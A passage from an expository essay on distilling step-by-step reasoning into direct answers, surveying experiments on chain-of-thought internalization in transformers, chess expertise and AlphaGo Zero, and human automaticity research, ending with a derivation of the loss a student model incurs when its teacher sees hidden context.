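One layer cannot make 25 moves in sequence, but on a clock it can add up all the moves at once and find the remainder after dividing by n. Tsilivis and colleagues found other signs that the layers do not carry out the old steps one after another. Among networks with the same number of parameters, wide ones internalized more often than deep ones, and networks with 25 layers, one for each move, did poorly. Internalization also worked for a device whose inputs rearrange three objects, where the order of the inputs matters. Earlier theoretical work had shown that every semiautomaton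 has a shortcut whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

The networks learned to combine 25 arbitrary numbers without written steps. They cannot have memorized the cases, because there were far more possible sequences than training examples. People don't seem able to do anything like this. In Taatgen and Lee's account, practice gives them shortcuts only for particular sums. Here the comparison with human skill makes distillation look less promising than it is.

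Internalized networks did much worse, however, when Tsilivis and colleagues tested them on sequences with unusual totals, and their accuracy on these sequences fell further as training removed more of the steps. Networks that wrote out their steps did almost as well as they did on typical sequences. Their explanation is that a network that writes its steps only adds one move to one position at a time, while an internalized network has to find the remainder for a sum of many moves. On a clock with five hours, 25 moves can add up to anything from 0 to 100, but nearly all random sequences total between 30 and 70. An internalized network can therefore get every common total right without having learned to handle a total of 90.

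This result supports the worry that a student's answers deserve less trust than the steps that produced its training data. The written procedure was correct for every sequence, but the student matched it only on the kind of sequence it had practised.

A person who has compiled a shortcut still has the general rules and can return to them in an unfamiliar case. A network can also keep both if its training preserves the steps. Tsilivis and colleagues trained one transformer on a mixture of full, partial and empty chains of thought, with a hint about how long each answer should be. It learned to answer directly and to write out every step on request, without a separate training stage for each removal of steps.

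Networks internalized clocks with 11 or 13 hours less often than clocks with 14, 15 or 16. Tsilivis and colleagues prove that a network can follow a 12-hour clock by following a three-hour clock and a four-hour clock in parallel, which takes a narrower network than following all 12 hours at once. An 11-hour clock cannot be split this way because 11 is prime. The researchers conjecture that this explains the difference, so a task may be easier to internalize the better it divides into parallel parts.

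### Why answers alone are not enough

In both sets of experiments, the networks could represent a shortcut but could not learn it from final answers alone. *Parity* problems show why. Each input is a row of n bits, and the answer is whether a hidden set of k of those bits contains an odd number of ones. A guess at the set that is wrong by a single bit predicts the answer no better than a coin toss. Final answers therefore give no signal that a network is nearly right, so they can't guide training toward the hidden set.

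Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, proved that training in stages solves this problem. Their written steps form a tree, with the parity of pairs of bits at the bottom, then the parity of pairs of pairs, and so on up to the answer. Each new stage of training blanks out another level of the tree, and another layer of the network takes over the work of that level. The whole process needs only

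$$L = \log_2 k$$

stages. For 64 hidden bits, six stages do what would take 63 if the steps disappeared one at a time. The number of training examples grows as a power of n, whereas comparable training on answers alone stays near chance with that many examples.

The halving resembles composition, but the proof concerns a much simplified transformer. Huang, Zhu and colleagues build in the operation that combines two bits, restrict which positions each layer can attend to, and round the network's weights after every stage. They also leave blank positions where the steps used to be, so the network still has that space for computation. Most importantly, someone has to know the right tree in advance.

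Tsilivis and colleagues proved a related result for a one-layer network, which ends up counting all the hidden bits at once. Unlike the counters they trained, this network is correct on every possible input. They attribute the difference mainly to the function that tells odd totals from even ones. They fixed this function in the proof, while the trained counters had to learn the corresponding one from examples.

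### How many steps a pass can absorb

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, measured how long a chain of steps models can discover without being shown any of them. The test problem is a star-shaped network of points with several arms of equal length. The model is given all the connections and the point at the tip of one arm, and must name the first point on the path from the centre to that tip. The arms look alike near the centre, so the model must trace the whole arm. They trained each model on arms of a single length and gave it only the final answers.

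A small eight-layer transformer could handle arms three steps long. The far larger GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B could handle five steps. GPT-5.4 reached seven, although Xu and colleagues could not train it and could only give it examples in its prompt. These figures are generous because any result detectably better than guessing counted as success.

Models that trained on arms of six, seven or eight steps never got beyond guessing, but models that trained on five steps could solve some problems of up to eight. The models therefore had the capacity for longer chains, but training on those chains failed to find a method when only a fully correct computation earned credit. When Xu and colleagues let a model write its steps, it solved arms of 20 steps after only 20 updates to its parameters. Gradually removing the written steps raised the small transformer's limit from three steps to six, but only on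 stars with two arms.

A different kind of gradual training gets much further. In *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up to a Limit*, Huang, Nickell and colleagues (2026) never showed their models any written steps. Each problem gives premises about made-up attributes ("if Alex is a zorbi, then ...") and asks for the next step of a proof. Its *lookahead* is the number of steps one must search ahead to tell the right next step from a wrong one. They started with easy problems and raised the maximum lookahead by a fixed amount each time a model reached 98% accuracy.

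Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, reached 98% accuracy on problems with a lookahead of up to 256. When trained with the same amount of computation but on the full range of difficulty from the start, it stayed at about 45%. The network has far fewer than 256 layers, so it cannot be searching one step per layer. It could look 256 steps ahead if each layer doubled the span of premises already joined together, since eight doublings make 256.

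Progress slowed as training continued. Huang, Nickell and colleagues fitted the lookahead L that a model had reached after an amount of computation C with the curve

$$L = L_{\max}\left(1 - e^{-(C/C_0)^k}\right),$$

which levels off at $L_{\max}$. The estimated ceilings were 51, 82 and 235 for three sizes of Pythia, a family of open models that all trained on the same text. Qwen3-0.6B had a ceiling of 324, but only about 120 if it started from random parameters, so what a model already knows matters as well as its size. Some of these ceilings lie well beyond the data. The largest Pythia model had reached only 133. The slowdown itself is clear, however: a middle-sized model spent 42% of its computation on getting from 70 to 75.

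The skill also helped somewhat with reasoning in ordinary language. A slightly larger Qwen model trained with the gradual increase did better on 11 of 14 such tests than a copy trained on the same kind of problem without it. Each of these results comes from a single training run.

These experiments are encouraging for iterated amplification, which also trains the student on easy questions before harder ones, but they suggest that the increase in difficulty each round can be too large. Qwen3-0.6B reached a lookahead of 256 when the lookahead was increased by 8 or 16 at a time, but it got stuck at 192 with increases of 32 and at 128 with increases of 64. In the table-lookup example, every round doubles the number of steps, so going from 128 to 256 would be an increase of 128. An amplified system may well produce correct answers faster than a student can learn to give them directly.

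### Direct answers from frontier models

Most of these experiments use small networks and artificial tasks. A broader measure comes from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), Ward, Gould and Woodruff tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, programming and general knowledge. The models had to answer without any written reasoning. Using measurements or estimates of how long a person would need for each question, the researchers calculated the human time at which each model succeeds on half of the questions.

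For GPT-5.5 this *time horizon* is about three minutes. Across models, the horizon has doubled roughly every 373 days since 2019, with a 95% interval of 167 to 691 days. When models can write out their reasoning, their horizon on software tasks doubles in about 182 days. The two trends separated after GPT-4, and Ward and colleagues attribute most of the progress since then to longer written reasoning.

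The three-minute figure is rough. Some of the questions test recall more than reasoning, and another model, Claude Opus 4.7, estimated many of the human times. The trend was roughly the same when the analysis included only questions with measured times.

In September 2026, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra probably had a horizon of 15 to 40 minutes, already longer than the seven minutes or so that Ward and colleagues had projected for 2028. The model scored 98% or more on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, which left too few hard questions to measure its horizon, so the testers added ten imaginary benchmarks of very long tasks and assumed that it would fail all of them. The estimate depends heavily on this assumption, since it is 19 minutes with the imaginary benchmarks and two and a half hours without them.

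When answering without written steps, GPT-5.5 solved 1% of the abstract visual puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, and Astra solved 55%. On a task that requires following a series of lookups, also without written steps, GPT-5.5 scored 63% and Astra scored 100%.

Subramani wrote questions that link several facts, so that they could not have been in Astra's training data. To answer one of them, the model has to identify the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in his surname and name the chemical element with that atomic number. Astra always answered this correctly, and GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, did so 30% of the time. When the question described Belgrade only as the capital farthest down the Danube, Astra's score fell to 70%. When Astra also had to work out the river from Albert Einstein's birthplace, its score was 20%. Subramani puts Astra's limit at four or five such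 links and Sol's at two or three.

Subramani suspects that Astra's design explains the jump. The model is a *looped* transformer, which sends its input through some of its layers more than once before it produces a token. A second pass gives it another chance to look up a fact that depends on one it has already found. But OpenAI, according to Subramani, credits the model's greater general intelligence. If Subramani is right, engineers can raise the depth limit by changing the architecture, which practice can't do for a person. Each direct answer would still get a limited number of passes.

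### What compresses and what still needs steps

Adding meaningless text to a prompt can help a model answer correctly without written steps. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt made Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 answer competition mathematics problems immediately, and it solved 45% of them. It solved 51% when he put a count from 1 to 300 between the problem and the answer, and repeating the problem had the same effect. The count contains no reasoning and adds no sequential passes, but it gives the network more positions at which to compute in parallel. Some direct answers therefore fail because the network has too few positions, even though the calculation would fit into its layers.

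Reasoning is easiest to compress when its parts don't depend on one another, as with the separate criteria in a judgement. *Ceiling of a Task* makes the general point that on some tasks a model can drop its whole chain of thought without losing accuracy. On these tasks, a round of distillation may lose no accuracy either.

Multiplication and the clocks can also be compressed, but the network has to replace the long chain of steps with a different computation. Engineers then need to train the network toward that computation by gradually removing the written steps or making the problems harder. They also need to test the result separately, because the new computation may be wrong even if the written method is correct.

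Other tasks still need written steps. Without writing, Astra solved only 31% of sudoku puzzles and 15% of KenKen puzzles, a similar number puzzle, although many of the puzzles take people only a few minutes. In such puzzles, one deduction often makes the next one possible. Better training may improve some of these results, as it did for nine-digit multiplication. But where no shallow method exists, more examples cannot help, and the model has to write out steps or go through its layers more times.

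Engineers can also remove only some of the written steps. GPT-2 Small never learned to multiply 11-digit numbers without any written steps, but with some of them removed it got more than 70% of the problems right and ran four times as fast as with all of them. A round of amplification and distillation could likewise aim for a model that skips the steps it can learn to do internally and writes down the rest.

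## Chess memory, and chess search trained into a network

Chess players work through sequences of moves step by step, and they also see at a glance which moves deserve attention. In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) argued that practice turns slow deduction into fast perception. Psychologists have tested this idea mainly by measuring how well players remember positions. Computer scientists have more direct evidence, because they can switch off a program's search and measure how well its network plays alone.

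### Five seconds with a position

In a 1946 book, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot described how chess players of different strengths choose a move. He found no large differences in how far ahead they looked or how many moves they considered, but the best players found good moves much sooner. Gobet's *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess* repeats de Groot's observation that the world champion Max Euwe understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after 15 minutes.

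De Groot also briefly showed players an unfamiliar position from a master game and asked them to rebuild it on another board. According to *Expert Memory* (Gobet, 1998), a grandmaster placed 93% of the pieces correctly after seeing the position for two to five seconds, while the weakest player barely managed 50%.

Chase and Simon repeated the test with a master, a good amateur (Class A in the American rating system) and a beginner. Each player saw a position for five seconds and then replaced the pieces he could remember. In middle-game positions with about 25 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly at the first attempt, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When Chase and Simon scattered the pieces at random, the master lost his advantage, so he did not simply have a better memory. All three players did worse on these random boards than the beginner had done on real positions.

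He also did not rely on remembering particular games. In another set of nine positions, he recognized four within a second, but he put back only slightly more of the pieces in those four (83%) than in the other five (79%).

Chase and Simon proposed that the master remembered chunks. People can keep only about seven items in short-term memory, so 16 pieces fit only if several of them count as one item. To find the chunks, Chase and Simon first asked the players to copy a position that stayed in view on a second board, and assumed that a player takes in one chunk per glance. Video recordings showed that pieces placed after the same glance usually followed one another within two seconds. When a player looked back at the position before placing the next piece, the interval averaged about three seconds. Players couldn't look back at the position in the memory test, so Chase and Simon treated any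 pause of more than two seconds as the boundary between two chunks.

They checked this rule by recording whether one of two successive pieces attacked or defended the other, and whether the two were adjacent or shared a colour or type. Pieces placed in quick succession had far more of these relations than expected by chance, while pieces placed on either side of a long pause were related about as often as randomly chosen pairs. The pattern of relations within a chunk was also similar in the two tasks (r = 0.89). More than three quarters of the master's chunks were of three familiar kinds: pawn chains, the defences around a castled king, and clusters of pieces of one colour.

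In the middle-game positions, the master's first chunk averaged 3.8 pieces against the beginner's 2.4, as predicted. But he also recalled more chunks per position, 7.7 against 5.3, which contradicted the prediction that the number would not differ if all players have the same short-term memory. Chase and Simon suggested that he might organize chunks into larger structures, or fill in part of the board from his general knowledge of chess.

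### How many patterns a master knows

Psychologists often write that a chess master knows about 50,000 patterns. The figure comes from a program by Simon and Gilmartin that recognized stored groups of pieces and kept references to them in a small short-term memory. It remembered more than a Class A player but less than a master. Simon and Gilmartin extrapolated from its results and estimated that a grandmaster needs between 10,000 and 100,000 patterns, roughly the number of words an educated person knows. So the estimate depends on the design of one program, and nobody has counted the patterns in a player's memory.

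The psychologist Dennis Holding thought the number was much too high. If a player stores only a relation, such as a bishop attacking a knight that a pawn protects, one chunk can serve for both colours and anywhere on the board. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of random and distorted chess positions*, tested this with 25 players and mirror images of real positions. Reflecting a position from top to bottom swaps White's and Black's sides of the board, and reflecting it from left to right moves a castled king to the other wing. Both reflections preserve every attack and defence, so players who store only relations should remember the mirrored positions as well as the originals.

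| Players | Pieces recalled, original left-right order | Pieces recalled, left and right reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Masters | 77.3% | 62.9% |
| Experts | 49.7% | 38.6% |
| Class A | 34.5% | 27.5% |

Swapping the two colours' sides made no reliable difference to recall, but reversing left and right lowered it by about ten percentage points on average. In a simulation where every stored pattern specified exact squares, recall fell by 11.4 points. Players therefore seem to store many chunks together with their location. This is useful because the same pair of pieces can have a different use elsewhere on the board. For example, a bishop may control nine squares from the middle of the board but only one from near the corner.

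The result removes Holding's reason for preferring a smaller number but does not confirm the figure of 50,000. Masters still recalled most of a reversed position, and Gobet and Simon accept that players may also store some patterns without a fixed location. But the evidence that players store patterns with their locations fits Taatgen and Lee's account of practice, in which a skill consists largely of shortcuts for particular cases.

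### From chunks to templates

The original theory could not easily explain two findings. First, players who did another task between seeing a position and rebuilding it forgot very little, although the other task should have driven the chunks out of short-term memory. The theory also assumed that learning a new chunk takes about eight seconds, so by its account players had too little time to move the position into long-term memory. Second, masters described positions in broader terms than groups of four or five pieces would allow.

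Gobet and Simon therefore proposed that chunks grow into *templates* when a player meets them often. A template has a fixed core of about a dozen pieces, typical of positions from a common opening, and slots for the details that vary. A master may need hours to learn a template but can fill its slots quickly. When he recognizes the opening, he recalls the core at once and has to note only the details of this game. The theory also lowers the estimated capacity of visual short-term memory to three items, so it predicts that masters recall fewer and much larger groups than Chase and Simon had found.

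Gobet and Clarkson, in *Chunks in expert memory*, tested this prediction on 12 players. The master tested in 1973 was out of practice, and they suspected that he had put back small groups partly because a hand can hold only four or five pieces, so they had players rebuild positions on both a real board and a computer screen. On the screen, the masters put back groups of up to 15 pieces, and in most cases players put back no more than three groups. Both results support template theory over the original version, though only four of the players were masters.

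The result for random boards also needed correcting. In *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, Gobet and Simon (1996) reviewed 13 experiments and found that the strongest players remembered more than the weakest in all but Chase and Simon's. The advantage is small. A player rated 400 points higher on the Elo scale, which measures playing strength, remembers about one more piece on a random board and about five more on a real one. Most of the individual experiments had too few players to detect the difference on random boards.

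The theory can explain this advantage because a player who knows more patterns will more often find one that has arisen by accident. In simulations, the program recalled random boards better as it learned more chunks from real games. The advantage is harder to explain with theories that attribute masters' memory to a deeper understanding of the position, because a random board has no deeper meaning.

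### Recognition or search?

A theory of chess skill has to explain how memory helps players choose good moves. Chase and Simon proposed that each chunk serves as the condition of a production rule that suggests a move. In their account, recognition guides each step of a player's search, because when she imagines making the suggested move, she sees new patterns in the resulting position that suggest further moves.

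Holding instead explained skill by search, evaluation and general knowledge. He objected that most chunks consist of pawns and suggest few moves, that they are too small to be useful, and that strong players search further ahead than the theory allows. Gobet and Simon (1998), in *Pattern Recognition Makes Search Possible*, conceded that the original theory had made chunks too small and their storage in long-term memory too slow, and said that templates had solved both problems. They rejected the point about pawns, because players can judge from the arrangement of pawns where their other pieces belong. They agreed that stronger players search slightly deeper, but found no evidence that these players consider more alternatives. As evidence that patterns trigger moves, they noted that players often prefer a familiar winning sequence to a shorter but unusual one.

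Holding and Reynolds showed chess players partly random positions for a few seconds and then asked for the best move. Stronger players remembered the positions no better than weaker players but searched them more effectively. Gobet and Simon replied that players recognize patterns throughout their search, including in positions they only imagine, so a memory test on the starting position cannot measure how much recognition contributes.

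This reply also weakens the recall experiments as evidence that recognition produces good moves, because if memory for the starting position cannot refute that claim, it cannot confirm it either. Years of analysis could give a player an excellent memory for positions even if she won her games by calculating. The recall simulations don't support the claim either, because they only put pieces back on the board and did not choose moves.

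Speed chess is more relevant evidence because it measures actual play. *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance* (Burns, 2004) studied tournaments with games of about five minutes, less than 5% of the normal time. Results in these games accounted for up to 81% of the variation in players' ratings. If players have almost no time to search, most of the difference between them must come from fast processes such as recognition.

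Chang and Lane (2018), in *It Takes More Than Practice and Experience to Become a Chess Master*, dispute the assumption that speed chess leaves little time for calculation. In *There Is Time for Calculation in Speed Chess* (2016), they had found that players make most moves very quickly and save considerable time for the important ones. Stronger players also calculated more, and more accurately. If good players are better at both recognition and search, then performance in fast and slow chess should be highly correlated.

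Chabris and Hearst used a computer to count grandmasters' blunders at different speeds, defining a blunder as a move at least one and a half pawns worse than the program's choice. The grandmasters made 5.02 blunders per 1,000 moves in classical games, with about three minutes per move, and 6.85 in rapid games, with less than 30 seconds. Chabris and Hearst saw this as evidence for the importance of search. Gobet drew the opposite conclusion, because a sixfold cut in thinking time had increased blunders by only 36%. Neither view had predicted how large the increase should be, so the result doesn't settle the disagreement. Counting blunders also misses small inaccuracies, which Gobet points out probably decide more games at this level.

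Both sides accept that masters need both recognition and search. *A pattern-recognition theory of search in expert problem solving* presents Gobet's computer model, which combines them. Templates make the model's search deeper by suggesting moves automatically, and shorter by evaluating positions that it would otherwise have to analyse. In a version with 150,000 chunks, meant to approximate a grandmaster, templates suggest 62% of the moves, smaller chunks 23% and general rules of thumb the rest. Nobody has measured these proportions in people.

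### AlphaGo Zero with and without its search

No experimenter can remove a grandmaster's ability to search while leaving her recognition intact, but the equivalent is easy with AlphaGo Zero, which learned by expert iteration. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues measured its strength both with search and with the network alone in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*.

The network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each move, **p**, and an estimate, v, of who will win. Before each move in training, the program runs 1,600 simulations, which takes about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation follows moves that have led to good positions so far, or moves that the network rates highly but the search has seldom tried. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the search uses this value to update its estimates of the moves that led there. After all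 the simulations, the search gives each move a probability that rises with how often it explored that move. These probabilities, **π**, usually favour much stronger moves than **p** does.

The program plays whole games against itself in this way, and the rules of Go determine the winner, z. Training then adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce

$$\ell = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

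The middle term is the distillation step. Minimizing it makes the network's move probabilities more like those of the search, and has the same effect as minimizing the KL divergence between the two. The first term makes the network better at predicting the actual winner, and the last discourages extreme parameter values.

The largest version trained for 40 days on 29 million games. Silver and colleagues then held a tournament in which each program had five seconds per move, except the network on its own, which played its most probable move.

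| Program | Uses search | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | No | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat leading professionals 60–0 online | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | Yes | 5,185 |

The network alone was almost as strong as AlphaGo Fan, which ran on 176 graphics processors and searched before every move. Distillation had therefore let a single pass through the network replace a great deal of search. But adding search to the same network still raised its rating by 2,130 points. A lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four, and if the scale held over a gap this large, the network alone would beat the full program about once in 200,000 games. Because these ratings come from the end of training, they don't show whether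 the gap was growing or shrinking.

The quality of the teacher mattered more than how closely the student matched human play. Silver and colleagues trained another network of the same design to predict human experts' moves. It predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught program became the stronger player within 24 hours.

Human beginners learn early about *ladders*, capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in training. One possible reason is the depth limit, since each move in a ladder depends on the one before.

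The approach also works for games other than Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes AlphaZero, which applied a similar method to chess and shogi, given only the rules of each game.

### Chess networks that play without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, carried out something close to a single large round of distillation. As the teacher, they used Stockfish, a leading chess program that relies on search, to evaluate the legal moves in positions from 10 million games. They then trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict these evaluations, using about 15 billion examples. To play, the transformer estimates the value of each legal move and chooses the best, without examining any replies. It reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on the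 website Lichess, a level typical of grandmasters, though it did not match Stockfish perfectly.

A network that plays without a search program may still look ahead internally. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, examined the network of Leela Chess Zero, a program modelled on AlphaZero. The network keeps separate internal activity for each square of the board. When the researchers altered the activity on squares that would matter only later in the best sequence of moves, the network's choice of next move often changed. They also trained a simple classifier on the network's internal activity, and it identified the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. They chose positions with one clearly best line of play, so the results don't show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary games.

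In Leela's network, an immediate choice can include some look-ahead. This complicates the dispute about human players, in which both sides treat immediate choices as recognition and slow ones as search. A grandmaster's first impression might also include look-ahead, but tests of how quickly she moves or how many pieces she remembers could not detect it.

### What the rules of the game correct

AlphaGo Zero went through many rounds of search and training without human examples, and later rounds corrected errors it had learned in earlier ones. Ten hours into the first run, it most often played a weak move in the corner. By 47 hours, it most often played a sequence that professionals also use, and it later replaced this with a new variation.

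Such corrections come from z, the actual winner, because a network that predicts wins from positions it keeps losing receives a large penalty. The search alone cannot explain them. It follows the rules exactly, so it never considers an illegal move, but it evaluates most of the positions it reaches with the same network it is helping to train. If the network overrates a certain kind of position, the search will tend to favor moves that lead there.

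Iterated amplification has no equivalent of z, the game's final result, so if a wrong answer to a sub-question goes unnoticed, the student learns it and the next round builds on it. AlphaGo Zero shows that a network can absorb the results of its own search over many rounds when an outside result keeps correcting it. There is much less reason to expect this to work when people must judge the answers themselves.

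Even in Go, the result reveals only the mistakes that affect the game. When a program plays itself, both sides may misjudge a position in the same way. Neither will then exploit the error, and the result may even reinforce it.

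## Why practice needs consistent answers

In chess and Go, a given position has the same best moves every time it comes up. In other tasks, the right response to the same cue keeps changing, and psychologists have found that people can practise such tasks for weeks without the tasks becoming automatic. Distillation has a similar problem when a teacher's answers depend on something the student can't see.

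### Searching for letters and digits

*Controlled and Automatic Human Information Processing* (Shiffrin and Schneider, 1977) describes the best-known experiments on this question. At the start of each trial, a person memorizes one to four characters. They then see 20 displays, called frames, in rapid succession. Each frame has four positions arranged in a square. One to four of these positions hold characters, and any others hold random dots. In half of the trials, one of the memorized characters, the *target*, appears in a frame. The other characters in the frames are *distractors*. The person has to say whether there was a target.

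In one sample trial, the person memorizes 7, 4, 8 and 1. The frames show consonants such as K, G and J, two at a time, until a 4 appears and she reports it. For her, digits are always targets and consonants are always distractors. This is *consistent mapping*, in which a stimulus always calls for the same response. In *varied mapping*, the required response to a stimulus changes between trials. A person might memorize M, J, D and G on one trial and correctly report a D. On the next trial she memorizes C, J, K and H, so D is now a distractor she has to ignore.

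Shiffrin and Schneider defined the *load* as the number of memorized characters multiplied by the number of characters in each frame. With varied mapping, people missed far more targets as the load increased. With consistent mapping, the load made almost no difference, and even the highest load was easier than the lowest load with varied mapping.

Shiffrin and Schneider attributed the difference to two kinds of processing. With varied mapping, a person carries out a *controlled search*. She compares one memorized character with everything in the frame, then does the same with the next, and stops when she finds a match. Four memorized characters and two in the frame can require eight comparisons. With consistent mapping, the targets gradually come to attract her attention by themselves, so she can skip the comparisons. They call this *automatic detection*.

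Schneider, Dumais and Shiffrin (1982), in *Automatic/Control Processing and Attention*, report the same contrast in an experiment with words. People had to decide whether either of two words belonged to any of up to four categories. With varied mapping, each additional category added 92 milliseconds to the time it took to find a match, compared with 2 milliseconds with consistent mapping.

Long practice barely sped up the varied search. In another experiment that Schneider and colleagues review, each additional memorized item added 36.8 milliseconds to response time during the first five days and 36.0 milliseconds during days 26 to 30. People did respond faster overall, presumably because other parts of the task stayed the same from trial to trial.

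### Swapping targets and distractors

If practice teaches people to notice certain characters automatically, they should find it hard to stop. Shiffrin and Schneider tested this with four people who were new to the task. They used only consonants, nine from the first half of the alphabet and nine from the second, so that participants could not rely on the familiar difference between letters and digits. The targets were always the early letters for two participants and the late letters for the other two. In each trial, participants memorized four letters and looked for them in frames that showed two letters each.

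During the first 1,500 trials, each frame lasted 200 milliseconds. The share of targets that people detected rose from just over 50% to about 90%, while false alarms fell from about 12% to 3%. Participants said they kept rehearsing the memorized letters for about the first 600 trials and later only glanced at them. Another 600 trials used frames of 120 milliseconds, and by the end people detected about 82% of the targets. Shiffrin and Schneider estimated that people would have needed frames of 600 to 800 milliseconds to do as well with a controlled search.

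After these 2,100 trials, they swapped the two sets of letters, told the participants, and went back to 200 milliseconds. Detection dropped well below the same people's level before any practice. The participants began to rehearse the letters again, and improved very slowly. They had first reached 90% after about 900 trials, but needed about 2,100 to get back to it.

A return to controlled search would explain a drop to the starting level, but not below it. Shiffrin and Schneider's explanation is that the old targets still attracted attention even though they were now distractors. In a separate experiment, people were much more likely to miss a real target when a former target appeared elsewhere, in a position they were supposed to ignore.

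Longer practice made the change even harder. Shiffrin and Schneider took people who had done roughly 20,000 trials of such tasks and swapped the roles of letters and digits. When a trial contained two targets and each frame lasted 60 milliseconds, these people had detected both about 80% of the time. After the swap they did so about 20% of the time, and they barely improved over more than 1,500 further trials. All of them had predicted that the swap would make no difference. With varied mapping, switching between letters and digits had almost no effect on the same people. In those trials both targets and distractors had come to attract attention automatically, so the distractors had no advantage.

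### Other explanations

The psychologist Patricia Cheng objected in 1985 that people might simply have found a better way to organize the task. Someone who adds ten twos by making nine additions gets much faster if she instead remembers that two times ten is 20, although neither addition nor multiplication has become automatic. In the search task, a person who memorizes 7, 4, 8 and 1 can look for any digit rather than those four, so the number of memorized characters stops mattering.

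Another of Shiffrin and Schneider's experiments shows that people can become insensitive to the size of the memory set without consistent mapping. The researchers divided eight letters into two fixed groups of four and chose at random on each trial which group would supply the targets. The mapping was therefore varied, but people could learn the groups. With practice, they detected targets as well when they had memorized four letters as when they had memorized two. With eight other letters that had no fixed grouping, detection stayed much harder when they had memorized four. Shiffrin and Schneider concluded that the participants were still using a controlled search but comparing each letter with a whole group, though this explanation needed an extra assumption to fit all the data.

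In two experiments from 1986, the number of characters in the display had no effect under consistent mapping, even without long practice. This also weakens the original argument, because it suggests that something other than automatization may have produced part of the difference.

Neither objection explains the reversals well. Digits and letters were still two familiar categories after the swap, so people who had only learned to search by category could have searched for the other category immediately. When Shiffrin and Schneider doubled the frame time, the participants apparently did this. They performed better than with varied mapping but did not regain automatic detection. Reorganizing the task and automatizing it both seem to help, and the drop in performance after reversal is better evidence for automatization than the absence of a load effect is.

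### How consistent, and in what respect?

Few situations outside a laboratory are perfectly consistent. *Degree of consistent training* (Schneider and Fisk, 1982) quotes William James's advice never to allow an exception until a new habit is secure. James compared each lapse to dropping a ball of string one is carefully winding. Schneider and Fisk tested how much damage exceptions do. Nine people searched for single letters. Every letter was a target about equally often, but some were distractors more often than others. For every 10 trials as a target, a letter appeared as a distractor on 0, 5, 10 or 20 trials, depending on the letter. Five other letters were distractors on 61 trials for every nine on which they were targets.

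People improved more at detecting the more consistent letters. After 6,720 trials, they were no better at detecting letters that had been distractors twice as often as targets than at detecting the highly inconsistent ones. Letters that had been distractors half as often as targets did not differ reliably from fully consistent letters, although nine participants are too few to rule out a moderate difference. James's rule therefore seems stricter than necessary.

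Schneider and Fisk then made all four of these letters fully consistent and asked people to detect them while concentrating on another search. At first, people detected only about 5% of the letters that had been distractors twice as often as targets. On average, they detected the letters that had always been consistent about 30 percentage points more often. The ratios do not give a general threshold, because a distractor letter appeared in almost every frame of its trial and a target in only one, so 20 distractor trials meant about 235 appearances.

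Practice can also help when the correct response to a single item varies, as long as the rule stays the same. In *Development and transfer of automatic processing* (1990), people checked objects with several features against one to three memorized rules. They improved even when a feature did not always call for the same response, if the features had a consistent place in the rules. Most of the improvement carried over to new objects that followed the old rules, but less carried over to new rules.

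What people automatize may be narrower than the rule they would state. Kovacs and Ashby (2022), in *On what it means to automatize a rule*, had 29 people classify striped discs for 8,400 trials. The answer depended only on whether the stripes were shallow or steep. The participants were then tested on new discs, some with unfamiliar stripe widths and others with unfamiliar angles. Kovacs and Ashby concluded that practice had linked the familiar angles, but not the stripe widths, directly to a response. Participants could still apply the rule to other angles, but they had to think about it. The consistency that helped was between the relevant feature and the response.

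These results fit more than one theory of what people remember from practice. Gordon Logan, for instance, proposed that people retrieve past answers, which help only if they are still correct.

### When the teacher knows more than the student

In distillation, the teacher's answer may depend on a context c, such as a document or a search result, that the student doesn't receive. Suppose the amplified system checks the maintenance schedule to decide whether a late-night login to a company's network is suspicious. On the 70% of nights without maintenance, it gives answer A, suspicious. On the other 30%, it gives answer B, harmless. The student trains on the same log entries and answers, but without the schedule.

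The teacher is completely consistent, because it always gives the same answer to the same entry and schedule. For the student, however, identical questions have different answers. If the student gives A a probability s, its average loss under the single-answer penalty introduced earlier is

$$L(s) = -0.7\ln s - 0.3\ln(1-s).$$

The derivative, −0.7/s + 0.3/(1 − s), is zero at s = 0.7. The best student therefore answers A with a probability of 70% and B with 30%, and its loss is

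$$-0.7\ln 0.7 - 0.3\ln 0.3 \approx 0.61 \text{ nats}.$$

A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms. A student that gives A a probability of 99% does worse, with a loss of 1.39 nats, because it incurs a large penalty on nights with maintenance. No amount of training or extra capacity can reduce the loss below 0.61 nats while the schedule is missing.

The same reasoning works for any number of answers and contexts. The best student outputs the average of the teacher's answer probabilities, with each context weighted by how often it occurs with the question:

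$$S^*(A \mid Q) = \sum_c P(c \mid Q)\, T(A \mid Q, c).$$

When loss is measured by KL divergence, the remaining loss is the mutual information between the answer and the context, given the question. This is how much someone who already knows the question would learn about the answer, on average, from seeing the context. It is zero if the context never affects the answer or if the question already determines the context.

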